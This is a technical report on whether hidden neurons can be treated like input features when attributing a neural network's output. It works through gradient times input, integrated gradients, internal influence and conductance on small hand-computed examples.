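# Whether neurons behave like input features in explanations of a neural network's output, and what turning them off shows

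## Neurons, input features and class scores

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list (cat, dog, sports car and so on). It computes these scores in layers. The first layer processes the input, each later layer processes the output of the one before, and the last layer produces the scores. The units in the layers before the last are called hidden neurons. To explain a particular output, researchers usually divide it among the input features, such as pixels, words or the columns of a table. In a plain stack of layers, the input affects the output only through the neurons of each hidden layer, so researchers can also divide the output among the neurons of one of those layers.

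### A very small classifier

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightnesses x₁ and x₂, neither of them below zero. The hidden layer has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative result with zero. That replacement is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. (Real neurons usually add a constant to the sum as well, called a bias. This example leaves it out.) The output layer then takes one weighted sum of the neurons for each class:

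s_cat = 2h₁ + h₂

s_dog = −h₁ + h₂

For the picture (2, 1) the neurons come to 1 and 3, and the class scores to 5 for cat and 2 for dog. These raw scores are the logits. Most classifiers then pass them through a softmax, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_c = e^(s_c) / Σᵢ e^(sᵢ)

The results are positive and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. Here cat gets about 0.95 and dog about 0.05.

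"Class score" can mean the logit or the probability, and a neuron can change the logit without changing the probability. For example, h₂ enters both logits with weight 1, so raising it by one unit raises both logits by one unit and leaves the cat probability unchanged. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, prove that adding the same amount to every logit never changes the probabilities. Two trained networks can therefore give identical probabilities while their logits respond differently to the same neuron.

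That is an argument for using probabilities, which Lerma and Lucas mostly prefer. But *Feature Visualization* (2017) points out that a class's probability can rise just because the evidence for other classes fell. The rate at which a probability changes with its own logit, p(1 − p), also shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. It is already 0.045 in the example. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) describes the choice as still debated; most methods of its kind, which build heatmaps from a network's channels, use logits.

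The experiments on neurons differ on this point, so their numbers aren't always directly comparable. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) explains the logit of the top class. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) uses the softmax output when explaining single pictures. For language models, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between two logits. This avoids the trouble with h₂, because anything that adds equally to both logits cancels out.

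### Channels and MLP neurons

In an image network, the unit of study is often a group of neurons, called a channel, rather than a single neuron. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network slides each filter across the image, computes a weighted sum at every position, and then applies a ReLU or a similar function. On an image of five by five pixels, a three-by-three filter fits in nine positions, which makes nine neurons with identical weights. These nine neurons form a channel, which some papers call a feature map or simply a filter. They all respond to the same pattern, each at a different position in the image. In deeper layers, a filter spans all the channels of the layer below, so the pattern can be much more elaborate than an edge.

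Another reason to use channels is that there are far fewer of them. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* notes that networks often contain millions of neurons, whereas Inception V1, an image classifier from Google, has a little over 5,000 channels in nine convolutional layers. Dhamdhere and colleagues work with channels in this network, and score each channel by adding up the scores of its neurons. Leino and colleagues study VGG16, another standard image classifier. They use whole channels in a convolutional layer and single neurons in a later, fully connected layer, where each of the 4,096 neurons has its own weights on everything in the layer below.

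A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position it keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that vector. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. An MLP neuron is one of the numbers computed partway through the MLP.

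In current models that number usually comes from SwiGLU, which, according to *Prox* (2026), is the most widely adopted design of its type and appears in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes how a single neuron works in this design, using three weight vectors. The model takes a weighted sum of the residual stream with the "gate" weights and passes it through a smooth function similar to the ReLU. It multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, taken with the "input" weights, to get the neuron's activation. Then it multiplies the "output" weight vector by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a neuron at zero adds nothing. Unlike the ReLU neurons above, this kind of neuron can also go well below zero, so zero is somewhere in the middle of its range.

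An MLP neuron has the same weights at every token position, much as a channel's filter has the same weights across an image. Arora and colleagues nevertheless count the neuron at each position as a separate unit when they trace a computation. A language model's "classes" are the tokens in its vocabulary, and each token's logit is its score as the next token. For example, after "The parents", Arora and colleagues use the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" as the class score.

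In this report, a neuron is a unit of a hidden layer, and in a language model it is an MLP neuron unless otherwise stated. Some authors use the term more loosely. For example, *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to a single dimension of the output of any component, including attention heads.

### Dividing an output among the inputs

Attributing an output to input features means giving each feature a positive or negative number for its contribution to the output on one particular input. This is easy for a linear model. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the contribution of x₁ is w₁x₁. A deep network has no such fixed coefficients. The nearest equivalent is its gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly and the others are held still.

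At the picture (2, 1), the gradient of the cat logit is 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. A slightly brighter first pixel raises the cat logit, and a slightly brighter second pixel lowers it. Leino and colleagues reserve the word "influence" for such measures of sensitivity, as distinct from "attribution", which concerns shares of the output. The simplest way to get an attribution from these gradients is to multiply each one by the value of its input, as in the linear model. This method, called gradient times input, gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the first pixel and −1 × 1 = −1 for the second.

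*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets each product as an estimate of how much the output would drop if that input were set to zero, assuming the output keeps changing at the same rate. That assumption is often wrong. Setting the second pixel to zero raises the cat logit from 5 to 6, exactly as predicted. But setting the first pixel to zero lowers it from 5 to 1, a drop of 4 instead of the estimated 6, because h₁ reaches zero on the way and stops falling.

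A function of a single variable makes the failure complete. Let

z = min(2x, 1)

and take x = 1. As x rises from 0, z climbs at a rate of 2 until x reaches one half, and from there on it stays at 1. At x = 1 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 0 as well. Yet x is the only input there is, and without it z would be 0 instead of 1. All of the output is due to x, and the local gradient misses all of it. This is saturation. Dhamdhere and colleagues use the example with 2x as a hidden neuron (their preprint prints "max" where it needs "min"), and the problem is the same for neurons and for inputs.

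With two inputs, the cruder test of removing one and watching the output can also fail because of saturation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1. When both inputs are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to reach the cap. The gradient is also zero for both. Tested one at a time, neither input appears to matter, although removing both takes the output to zero.

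### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by looking at more than one point. They choose a reference input x′, called the baseline, which for images is typically all black. They then move in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, collect the gradient along the way and average it. The integrated gradient of feature i is that average times the distance the feature has moved:

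IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the output under study, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For z = min(2x, 1), with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1 and the distance from the baseline to the input is 1, so x gets an attribution of 1, the whole output. In the capped sum of two inputs, the same calculation from a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input an attribution of one half.

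These numbers come out right because integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means that the attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This follows from ordinary calculus, since adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change between its ends. Because the attributions add up to a fixed total, we can call each one a share of it.

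Gradient times input has no such guarantee, as the saturated function shows, but it can be complete for nonlinear functions. The two-pixel network isn't linear, and its products of 6 and −1 add up to the cat logit of 5. The same holds for any ReLU network without biases, measured from a baseline of zero, though most real networks have biases. Sarpong and Commey (2026) are therefore a little too strict when they write, in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that gradient times input is complete only for linear functions.

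In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps, and a function whose slope changes abruptly needs many of them. For z = min(2x, 1), five evenly spaced points ending at x = 1 give an attribution of 0.8 instead of 1, and 101 points give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5 per cent of the integral. If the attributions don't add up to the total that completeness requires, the sum needs more steps.

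Completeness doesn't determine which baseline to use. Sarpong and Commey show how much attributions depend on the baseline with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Each input gets one half from a baseline of (0, 0), but from a baseline of (1, 0) the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both attributions are complete and correct, but they explain different comparisons. In the second, x₁ has the same value at the baseline and the point, so it accounts for none of the change in output.

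Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. A near-zero score lets one treat the attributions as shares of the output itself. In the two-pixel network, the black picture has a cat logit of 0 but a cat probability of 0.5, so the attributions for the probability divide up only 0.45 of the 0.95. With a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the actual picture also gets an attribution of zero, however much the classification depends on its being black, because its value is the same as in the baseline.

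### The same methods on neurons

The formulas above need only a function and a list of numbers to feed it, so the xᵢ don't have to be pixels. The cat logit is also a function of the two hidden neurons, 2h₁ + h₂, and gradient times input gives them 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3. The total is again 5, now split between neurons. Researchers already attribute outputs to neurons in real models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports integrated gradients computed on the MLP neurons of Pythia-1b, a small language model. All 18 neurons that remained in the circuit after testing ranked among the top 35 by integrated gradients. A different gradient method had picked the candidates for testing, so these high ranks are at least partly independent evidence.

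The formulas can be computed for neurons, but it is less clear whether a method built for input features can be applied to them unchanged, because neurons can't vary independently the way pixels can. In the example, any two brightnesses make a possible picture. But h₁ can never exceed h₂, since x₁ − x₂ is never more than x₁ + x₂ when brightnesses can't be negative. Turning off h₂ while h₁ stays at 1 therefore gives the output layer a combination that no picture produces. The baseline is also harder to choose. It could be zero for every neuron or the values the neurons take on a black image, and in a network with biases those differ.

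Even if the method carries over from input features to neurons, the scores may behave differently. Leino and colleagues expect neurons' scores to vary less from one instance of a class to the next. They argue that the same concept can appear in the pixels in many different ways, so the influence of any given pixel varies a great deal between instances, while units inside the network generalise across them. For example, the pixel in the bottom left corner may be part of a wheel in one photograph and part of the road in the next, but a channel that responds to wheels can respond to them anywhere in the frame. If they are right, a single ranking of neurons might work for a whole class, which a single ranking of pixels would not.

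It does assume that a neuron represents much the same thing each time it is active, which isn't always true. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in the middle of Inception V1 that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars.

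## Neurons at a cut as inputs of the later network

Choose any hidden layer of a plain network f and cut the network there. The layers up to the cut form a function h, which turns an input x into a list of activations z, one number per neuron. The layers after the cut form a function g, which turns z into the output:

f(x) = g(h(x))

(In the cat-and-dog example, h₁ and h₂ stood for single neurons. From here on, h is the whole lower part.)

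The upper part g is itself a function, so any attribution method for inputs can run on it. One computes z = h(x) once and gives the method z instead of the pixels. The baseline can be h(x′), the activations that the baseline image produces.

Captum, a software library of attribution methods, includes hidden-layer versions of many methods for inputs. For example, its *Algorithm Descriptions* lists gradient times activation as the counterpart of gradient times input, and layer ablation as the counterpart of feature ablation. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) use the same cut to score "concepts", each a weighted combination of neurons. They show that earlier scores for concepts were already attribution methods run on g, and they derive seven more from methods designed for pixels.

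### A network small enough to do by hand

Take two inputs, two hidden neurons and one score:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = 2a₁ − a₂

The first two lines are h and the last line is g. At the input (2, 1) the activations are (3, 1) and the score is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5.

The gradient of g is 2 for a₁ and −1 for a₂, so raising a₁ slightly raises the score and raising a₂ slightly lowers it. Multiplying these gradients by the activations, 3 and 1, gives 6 and −1. Computing all four numbers requires only g and the activations, not x₁ and x₂.

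The chain rule computes each input's effect on the score by adding its effects through both neurons. Raising x₁ by one unit raises both neurons by one, which changes the score by 2 − 1 = 1. Raising x₂ by one unit raises a₁ and lowers a₂, and both changes raise the score, by 3 in total.

| | Value | Gradient | Gradient times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| a₂ | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
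| x₂ | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The products add up to 5 for the neurons and to 5 for the inputs, but they divide that score quite differently. One neuron has a negative product, although neither input does.

Because g is linear here, it is easier to attribute the score to the neurons than to the inputs. Setting a₁ to zero lowers the score by 6, and setting a₂ to zero raises it by 1, exactly the changes given by the products. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the score by 3, not 2, because a₂ reaches zero before x₁ does.

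The same is true of real classifiers at the last hidden layer, where each logit is a weighted sum of the neurons plus a constant. Fel and colleagues prove that four methods are optimal there: gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing a part and watching the output) and RISE (removing random groups of parts). Optimal means, among other things, that removing concepts in the order a method gives makes the logit fall as fast as possible. The theorem also covers single neurons, since a concept can be just one neuron. The plain gradient isn't among the four. A neuron with a large weight and a tiny activation has a large gradient, but turning it off hardly changes the logit.

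At earlier cuts g is nonlinear, and the methods disagree about neurons for the same reasons that they disagree about pixels.

### Which numbers move along the path

The instruction to "run integrated gradients on the neurons" is ambiguous. Arora and colleagues point out that the original paper on integrated gradients didn't apply it to the inside of a network, and that several incompatible versions have appeared since.

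The version in Captum moves all the activations of a layer together, in a straight line from their baseline values to their actual values. Another version, which Arora and colleagues describe as "pretending that y is an input variable", has a formula that, read literally, moves one neuron and holds the others at their actual values. The two versions can give very different answers. If the capped sum from earlier has two neurons as its inputs, moving both up from zero together gives each one half, as before. Moving either one alone, with the other already at 1, gives it zero, because the output stays at the cap throughout. In general, the one-at-a-time integral equals the change in output when that neuron alone returns to its baseline value, so completeness fails.

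*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) uses a version of integrated gradients for language models that gradually changes the model's input, averages the gradient at the hidden units along the way, and multiplies that average by the total change in those units. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, instead integrate the gradient along the curve that the activations trace as the input changes. They prove that the result equals conductance, the share of the inputs' integrated gradients that passes through each neuron.

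Any method for explaining a network's output in terms of its inputs can also be applied to the neurons at a cut, but the analyst still has to choose which numbers to vary. This question rarely comes up with pixels.

### Internal influence

Leino and colleagues avoid paths altogether. Their measure, internal influence, is the average slope of g with respect to a neuron:

χⱼ(f, P) = ∫ (∂g/∂zⱼ at z = h(x)) P(x) dx

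The measure is the average, over inputs x from a distribution P, of how fast the output changes with neuron j at the activations x produces. It has two settings besides the choice of cut.

The quantity of interest is the number that f returns, such as the score for one class or the difference between two classes' scores. The choice of quantity determines what is being explained. Leino and colleagues try both on a photograph of a sports car, at a convolutional layer in the middle of VGG16. For the "sports car" score, the two most influential units respond to a wheel and to the side of the car. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential unit responds to the hard top. That makes sense, since convertibles have wheels too. However, the evidence is a few illustrated pictures, not a count over many.

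Neurons can also be scored against other output quantities. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) score the channels of ResNet-50, another image classifier, on 50,000 photographs. They try the top logit, the sum of the top few logits, and the entropy of the output, which measures how undecided the network is. They use the top logit for their main analysis. They considered it intractable to score all 1,000 classes separately, because this would produce a value for every combination of image, neuron and class.

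The distribution of interest, P, determines which inputs the explanation is about. If P is a single picture, influence is the ordinary gradient at that picture. If P covers all the pictures of a class, influence describes the class, and if it covers the whole dataset, influence identifies neurons that matter in general. P can also cover the blends on the straight line between a baseline and a picture, which gives something close to integrated gradients without the final multiplication by distance. Captum implements only this last case, under the name "internal influence", with a baseline of zero unless the user supplies another. Dhamdhere and colleagues also use the line when they compare influence with conductance, so their criticism applies most directly to that choice of P.

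In the toy network, let P assign probability one half to each of the points (2, 1) and (1, 2). The output's gradients with respect to the two inputs are 1 and 3 at (2, 1), and 2 and 2 at (1, 2), where the second neuron is off. The inputs' influences over P are the averages, 1.5 and 2.5. The neurons' influences are 2 and −1 at both points, so their averages are also 2 and −1.

If any network is cut just before the output layer and the quantity of interest is a logit, each neuron's influence is its weight, whatever the image, so the class ranking and every instance ranking must agree. This agreement follows from the arithmetic of the last layer and is not evidence of what the neurons have learned. The comparison is a real test only if the cut is earlier or the quantity is nonlinear, such as a probability.

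### Three axioms for inputs

Leino and colleagues justify the average slope with axioms, properties that any reasonable measure should have, and prove that only the average slope has them all. They start with ordinary inputs.

Linear agreement means that in a linear model, an input's influence is its coefficient. In 2a₁ − a₂, for example, the influence of a₁ is 2 and the influence of a₂ is −1.

Distributional marginality requires input i to have the same influence on two functions if their slopes with respect to i match at every point that P can produce, whatever the functions do elsewhere. The reason is that a network's behaviour on inputs unlike its data is unpredictable, so an explanation shouldn't depend on it. The axiom adapts an older principle from cooperative game theory, the study of how to divide a joint payoff among players. The older principle requires equal influence only when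 the slopes match everywhere. Distributional marginality is therefore the stronger requirement, because it applies in more cases, although Leino and colleagues call it weaker.

Distribution linearity means that a neuron's influence over a mixture of inputs is the weighted average of its influence over each part. If 70 per cent of a class's photographs show daylight and 30 per cent show night, a neuron's influence over the class is 0.7 times its influence over the daylight photographs plus 0.3 times its influence over the night photographs.

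These three axioms leave only the average slope, and the proof starts with the case where P is a single point. If the function's slope in input i at that point is, say, 4, then the linear model 4xᵢ has the same slope there. By linear agreement, the influence of xᵢ in the linear model is 4. By distributional marginality, its influence in the original function must also be 4, because the two slopes match at the only point in P. Influence at a single point is therefore the gradient. Any distribution is a mixture of single points, so by distribution linearity, the influence over a distribution is the average of the slopes at its points.

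### Two axioms for neurons

Two further axioms extend the measure to neurons.

Slice invariance ("slice" is the paper's term for a cut) requires a neuron to have the same influence in equivalent cuts, so that its influence doesn't depend on how one describes the rest of the layer. Two cuts are equivalent for neuron j if the neuron has the same value in both for every input, and if forcing it to any other value has the same effect on the output in both.

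Preprocessing ties neurons to inputs. Suppose a model prices rugs from a table with columns for length, width and area, using the formula

price = 3 × area + 2 × length

A second model takes only length and width as inputs. It multiplies them in a hidden neuron and then applies the same formula. On every real rug, this neuron's value equals the one in the missing area column. The preprocessing axiom gives a value the same influence whether it is an input or the network computes it, so the neuron must have the column's influence, which is 3.

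Neurons and inputs can only be on equal terms if the influence of a neuron in f is the influence of an input of g. Leino and colleagues prove this as their Lemma 1:

χⱼ(g, P_Z) = χⱼ(f, P)

On the left, j is an input of g, and the average runs over P_Z, the distribution of activations that h produces from inputs such as photographs. On the right, j is a neuron inside f, and the average runs over the photographs themselves. The two are equal because the slope of g depends on a photograph only through its activations. This equality is the exact sense in which neurons are features of the later network. The lemma also shows that the lower network h affects the measure only by determining which activations occur and how often.

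By Theorem 2 in the paper, internal influence is the only measure that satisfies both slice invariance and preprocessing. The proof cuts the network again so that the middle contains only the original inputs and neuron j. By slice invariance, this doesn't change the neuron's influence. The neuron is now an extra column next to the raw inputs, like the area of the rug, so by preprocessing it gets an input's influence, which the earlier theorem determines.

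The theorem also needs the first three axioms, although its statement includes only slice invariance and preprocessing. A measure that assigned zero to every input and neuron would satisfy both. So would gradient times activation, because a neuron that copies an input has the same value and gradient as that input. The two axioms show that once someone has chosen a measure for inputs, there is at most one consistent way to extend it to neurons. They support treating neurons as features but don't determine which measure to use.

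They also leave open what belongs in g. In a language model, the residual stream carries information around the MLP neurons, so a proper cut has to include the stream as well as the neurons. We must also choose whether to hold later MLPs' outputs constant or let them respond to a change in the neuron. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* scores each neuron with the outputs of all other MLPs held constant, which amounts to making them further inputs of g. The paper notes that this undervalues neurons that work through later MLPs, while letting those MLPs respond can credit an earlier and a later neuron for the same effect. It finds "no clear unbiased choice". Forcing the neuron to a new value has different effects in the two cases, so the cuts aren't equivalent and slice invariance doesn't settle the choice. The paper's main result held up when the scoring was repeated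 on Pythia-1b with later MLPs allowed to respond.

### Which axioms a critic could refuse

I think linear agreement is the weakest of the five for neurons, though it looks like the safest, because a coefficient depends on units and a neuron's units are arbitrary. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the fact that multiplying a ReLU neuron's activation by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In the toy network, if we shrink a₂ to a tenth of its size and change its weight from −1 to −10, the score stays the same for every input. The influence of a₂ becomes −10, which is larger in magnitude than that of a₁, while its gradient times activation is still −1.

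Asiaee tested how such rescaling affects variance-based pruning, which removes the neurons whose activations vary least. With scaling factors between 0.01 and 100, the sets of neurons that the method kept in functionally identical networks overlapped no more than random sets would. The test didn't include raw influence, but that changes with scale too. Training doesn't set scales at random, so the effect in ordinary networks is probably smaller. Still, neurons, unlike pixels, aren't guaranteed to share one scale.

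A critic could replace linear agreement with the rule that an input's importance in a linear model is its coefficient times its value. With the other axioms unchanged, the same proof then leads to gradient times activation, averaged over P. Requiring completeness also means giving up linear agreement, since the influences 2 and −1 don't add up to the score of 5. Leino and colleagues reply that completeness suits measures that divide an output into shares, but needn't apply to measures of sensitivity. They add that even in game theory, only one of two measures of voting power has this property, and the right choice between them depends on how independent the voters are.

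Influence cannot detect saturation because it satisfies the axiom of distributional marginality. At x = 1, the function min(2x, 1) is flat, like a constant, so any measure that satisfies the axiom must treat the two functions alike there. Integrated gradients avoid this by using slopes at points between the baseline and the input, which may never occur under P. Anyone who thinks x deserves credit must therefore reject the axiom or choose a P that includes those points.

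The axiom also only partly achieves its purpose. Adding 10 × (area − length × width) to the price formula for rugs changes no real rug's price, because the extra term is always zero for real rugs, but it raises the influence of area from 3 to 13. A slope with respect to one input measures how the output changes when that input moves away from a real point and the others stay fixed. If the inputs depend on one another, this may produce an impossible combination.

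Integrated gradients have uniqueness theorems of their own, so having such a theorem isn't enough to choose between methods. The original theorem was wrong as stated. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that it relied on a cost-sharing result that assumes more demand never lowers the total cost. A network's output can fall when an input increases, so they needed an extra axiom to repair the claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves uniqueness in other ways, one of which requires that changing an input's units not change its attribution. Raw influence doesn't meet this requirement.

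Giving up distribution linearity changes what it means for a neuron to matter to a class. *ConSim* (2025) scores a concept for a class by its highest importance on any instance that the model assigns to the class. A concept that is decisive for one picture in a hundred therefore gets the maximum score, while an average would give it about a hundredth of that. But an average gives zero to a neuron that raises the score for half the class and lowers it equally for the other half. Averaging absolute slopes would fix this problem and keep distribution linearity, but it would break linear agreement for every negative coefficient.

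Integrated gradients along a straight line of activations violates slice invariance. Let the output be x₁ × x₂², and move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the numbers at the cut are x₁ and x₂², x₁ gets one half. If they are x₁ and x₂, and g does the squaring, x₁ gets one third, even though x₁ and its effect on the output are the same in both cases. A neuron's score therefore depends partly on which other neurons are at the cut. One could accept this on the grounds that the network's architecture fixes the layer anyway.

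A critic can still refuse to treat the earlier layers as preprocessing, but that means rejecting the analogy itself. The critic can say that the area neuron differs from the area column because someone can type a new number into the column, while the neuron changes only when length or width does. On that view, a neuron's importance should include how the inputs affect it. Dhamdhere and colleagues support this view with the example of a unit that computes −x and passes it straight to the output. The unit's influence is +1, even though the output falls as x rises.

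## What the layers below the cut change

Influence depends on the layers below the cut only through the activations they produce for real inputs. An attribution also needs a starting point and a route from there to the actual activations. In the ICLR 2019 version of *How Important Is a Neuron?*, Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the lower layers should determine that route. This is the main formal objection to treating neurons as input features.

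### Conductance

Their own measure, conductance, starts from integrated gradients at the inputs, which rest on the slope ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from the baseline x′ to the input x. In a plain stack of layers, the chain rule splits that slope into one term for each neuron yⱼ at the cut:

∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)

Each term is the effect of feature i on the output through one neuron. Putting a single term into the integral gives the conductance of neuron j for feature i:

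Condᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

Both slopes are evaluated at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Summing over all the input features gives the neuron's total conductance.

In the toy network of the last section, the score is 2a₁ − a₂, with a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and a₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Both neurons stay on all the way from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so the slopes are constant and the integrals are simple products:

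| | Through a₁ | Through a₂ | Total for the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total for the neuron | 6 | −1 | 5 |

The row totals are the integrated gradients of the inputs, and the column totals are the conductances of the neurons. Both sets of totals add up to the score of 5. The conductances add up to the score at whichever layer one cuts the network, so conductance satisfies completeness.

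The individual entries are also useful because they link neurons to particular parts of the input. In a network that judges the sentiment of reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three channels that carried attribution from the words "not good" in "this is not good". They then ran about 4,000 other sentences through the network, and those with high conductance for these channels mostly contained negations or diminishing phrases, with some errors. A different set of channels handled "not bad".

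Lundstrom and colleagues add up the entries over a patch of pixels to get each neuron's conductance for that patch. In a photograph with two traffic lights, they ranked the neurons of one convolutional layer by their conductance for the pixels around the right-hand light. When they set the top 1 per cent to zero, the pixel attributions moved to the left-hand light. A straight path drawn at the cut has no such entries, since the inputs don't appear in its formula.

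### One upper network, two required answers

The formal objection rests on an axiom called partition consistency. Suppose the inputs and the neurons at the cut can be divided into matching groups, so that each group of neurons depends only on its own group of inputs. The attributions of the neurons in each group must then have the same sum as the attributions of the matching inputs. In the simplest case, one neuron depends on a single input and no other neuron depends on it. Everything the input contributes passes through that neuron, so the two must get the same attribution.

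Theorem 2 in the paper covers methods that follow a single path at the cut, the same one whatever the lower layers compute. No such method satisfies partition consistency if the input attributions are integrated gradients.

The proof uses a network with two inputs and two neurons:

y₁ = x₁²

y₂ = x₂

output = √y₁ × y₂

For inputs that aren't negative, the square root undoes the square, so the output is x₁x₂. When the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the activations also start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 1). Integrated gradients give each input 1/2. Since y₁ depends only on x₁, and y₂ only on x₂, partition consistency requires 1/2 for each neuron as well.

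Now draw a straight path at the cut, so that both neurons equal t as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope of the output is y₂/(2√y₁) = √t/2 with respect to y₁, and √y₁ = √t with respect to y₂. The attributions are

y₁: ∫₀¹ (√t/2) dt = 1/3

y₂: ∫₀¹ √t dt = 2/3

(The paper prints 2/3 for y₁, because a factor of 1/2 is missing from the slope. The theorem stands, since 1/3 isn't 1/2 either.)

Conductance moves the inputs in a straight line instead. With x₁ = x₂ = t, the activations are y₁ = t² and y₂ = t. The slope with respect to y₁ is now t/(2t) = 1/2, and y₁ moves at the rate 2t. The slope with respect to y₂ is t, and y₂ moves at the rate 1:

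y₁: ∫₀¹ (1/2) × 2t dt = 1/2

y₂: ∫₀¹ t × 1 dt = 1/2

The two methods differ because they change the inputs in a different order. Halfway along the straight path at the cut, both neurons are at 0.5. This corresponds to x₁ at about 0.71 and x₂ at 0.5, so x₁ changes ahead of x₂. In a product, a factor that changes early, while the other factor is still small, gets less of the credit.

The published proof gets from the example to the theorem by using the original uniqueness theorem for integrated gradients, which Lundstrom and colleagues found to be wrong as stated. The proof can be completed without it. If the upper network is still √y₁ × y₂ but the lower layers simply copy the inputs, so that y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂, the integrated gradient of x₁ is 1/3, and partition consistency requires 1/3 for y₁. With the example's squaring in the lower layers, it requires 1/2. The upper network, the starting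 activations and the final activations are the same in both cases. Any method that uses only those three things, path-based or not, must give the same answer both times, so at least one of the answers must be wrong.

### How far the objection reaches

The theorem doesn't establish how large the disagreement is in an ordinary network, and partition consistency is little help there. In a fully connected layer, every neuron usually depends on every input, so the only available grouping puts all the inputs in one group and all the neurons in another. The axiom then requires nothing beyond completeness. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that the axiom applies only to specific types of network, and that singling out one method would take a further axiom. They don't prove that conductance is the only way to make the path depend on the lower layers, but they call it "arguably the most natural"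 one.

The two paths coincide in some networks, such as a ReLU network without biases, where halving the brightness of a picture halves every activation. A straight line from the black picture therefore produces a straight line at every cut, and conductance equals integrated gradients on the neurons. That is why the column totals above match the 6 and −1 calculated from g alone in the last section. Biases and operations such as normalisation can bend the path.

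A bent path also makes no difference if the layers above the cut only add up the neurons' separate effects. When the cut is at the last hidden layer, for example, each neuron's attribution for a logit is its weight times its change in activation, whatever the path. The two methods disagree only when the lower layers bend the path and the neurons interact above the cut.

Partition consistency also conflicts with the preprocessing axiom of Leino and colleagues, under which a number has the same importance whether it is an input or the network computes it. If someone adds a column c = x₁² to the data and a model computes √c × x₂, integrated gradients on the three columns give c an attribution of 1/3. The preprocessing axiom then requires 1/3 for a neuron that computes x₁², but partition consistency requires 1/2, so anyone who uses integrated gradients at the inputs can't satisfy both.

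Choosing partition consistency means trusting the scale on which the inputs are given. That may be reasonable for a table whose columns have natural units. It is harder to defend for pixels, because ordinary image files already store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so a straight line through the pixel values isn't a straight line through the amounts of light.

### A path from below

Shrikumar and colleagues show what it takes to treat neurons as features and still get conductance. They start from the total conductance of neuron j:

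Condⱼ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα

On a straight line, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which feature i moves, dxᵢ/dα. It is constant, so it can go inside the integral. The slope ∂F/∂yⱼ is the same for every feature, so it can come out of the sum:

Condⱼ(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ) × [Σᵢ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dα)] dα

By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which the neuron itself moves:

Condⱼ(x) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ/dα) dα

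The formula no longer contains the input features. It is now path integrated gradients, which generalizes integrated gradients to any path, with the neurons as the inputs of g. The path is the curve that the activations follow as the input moves from x′ to x.

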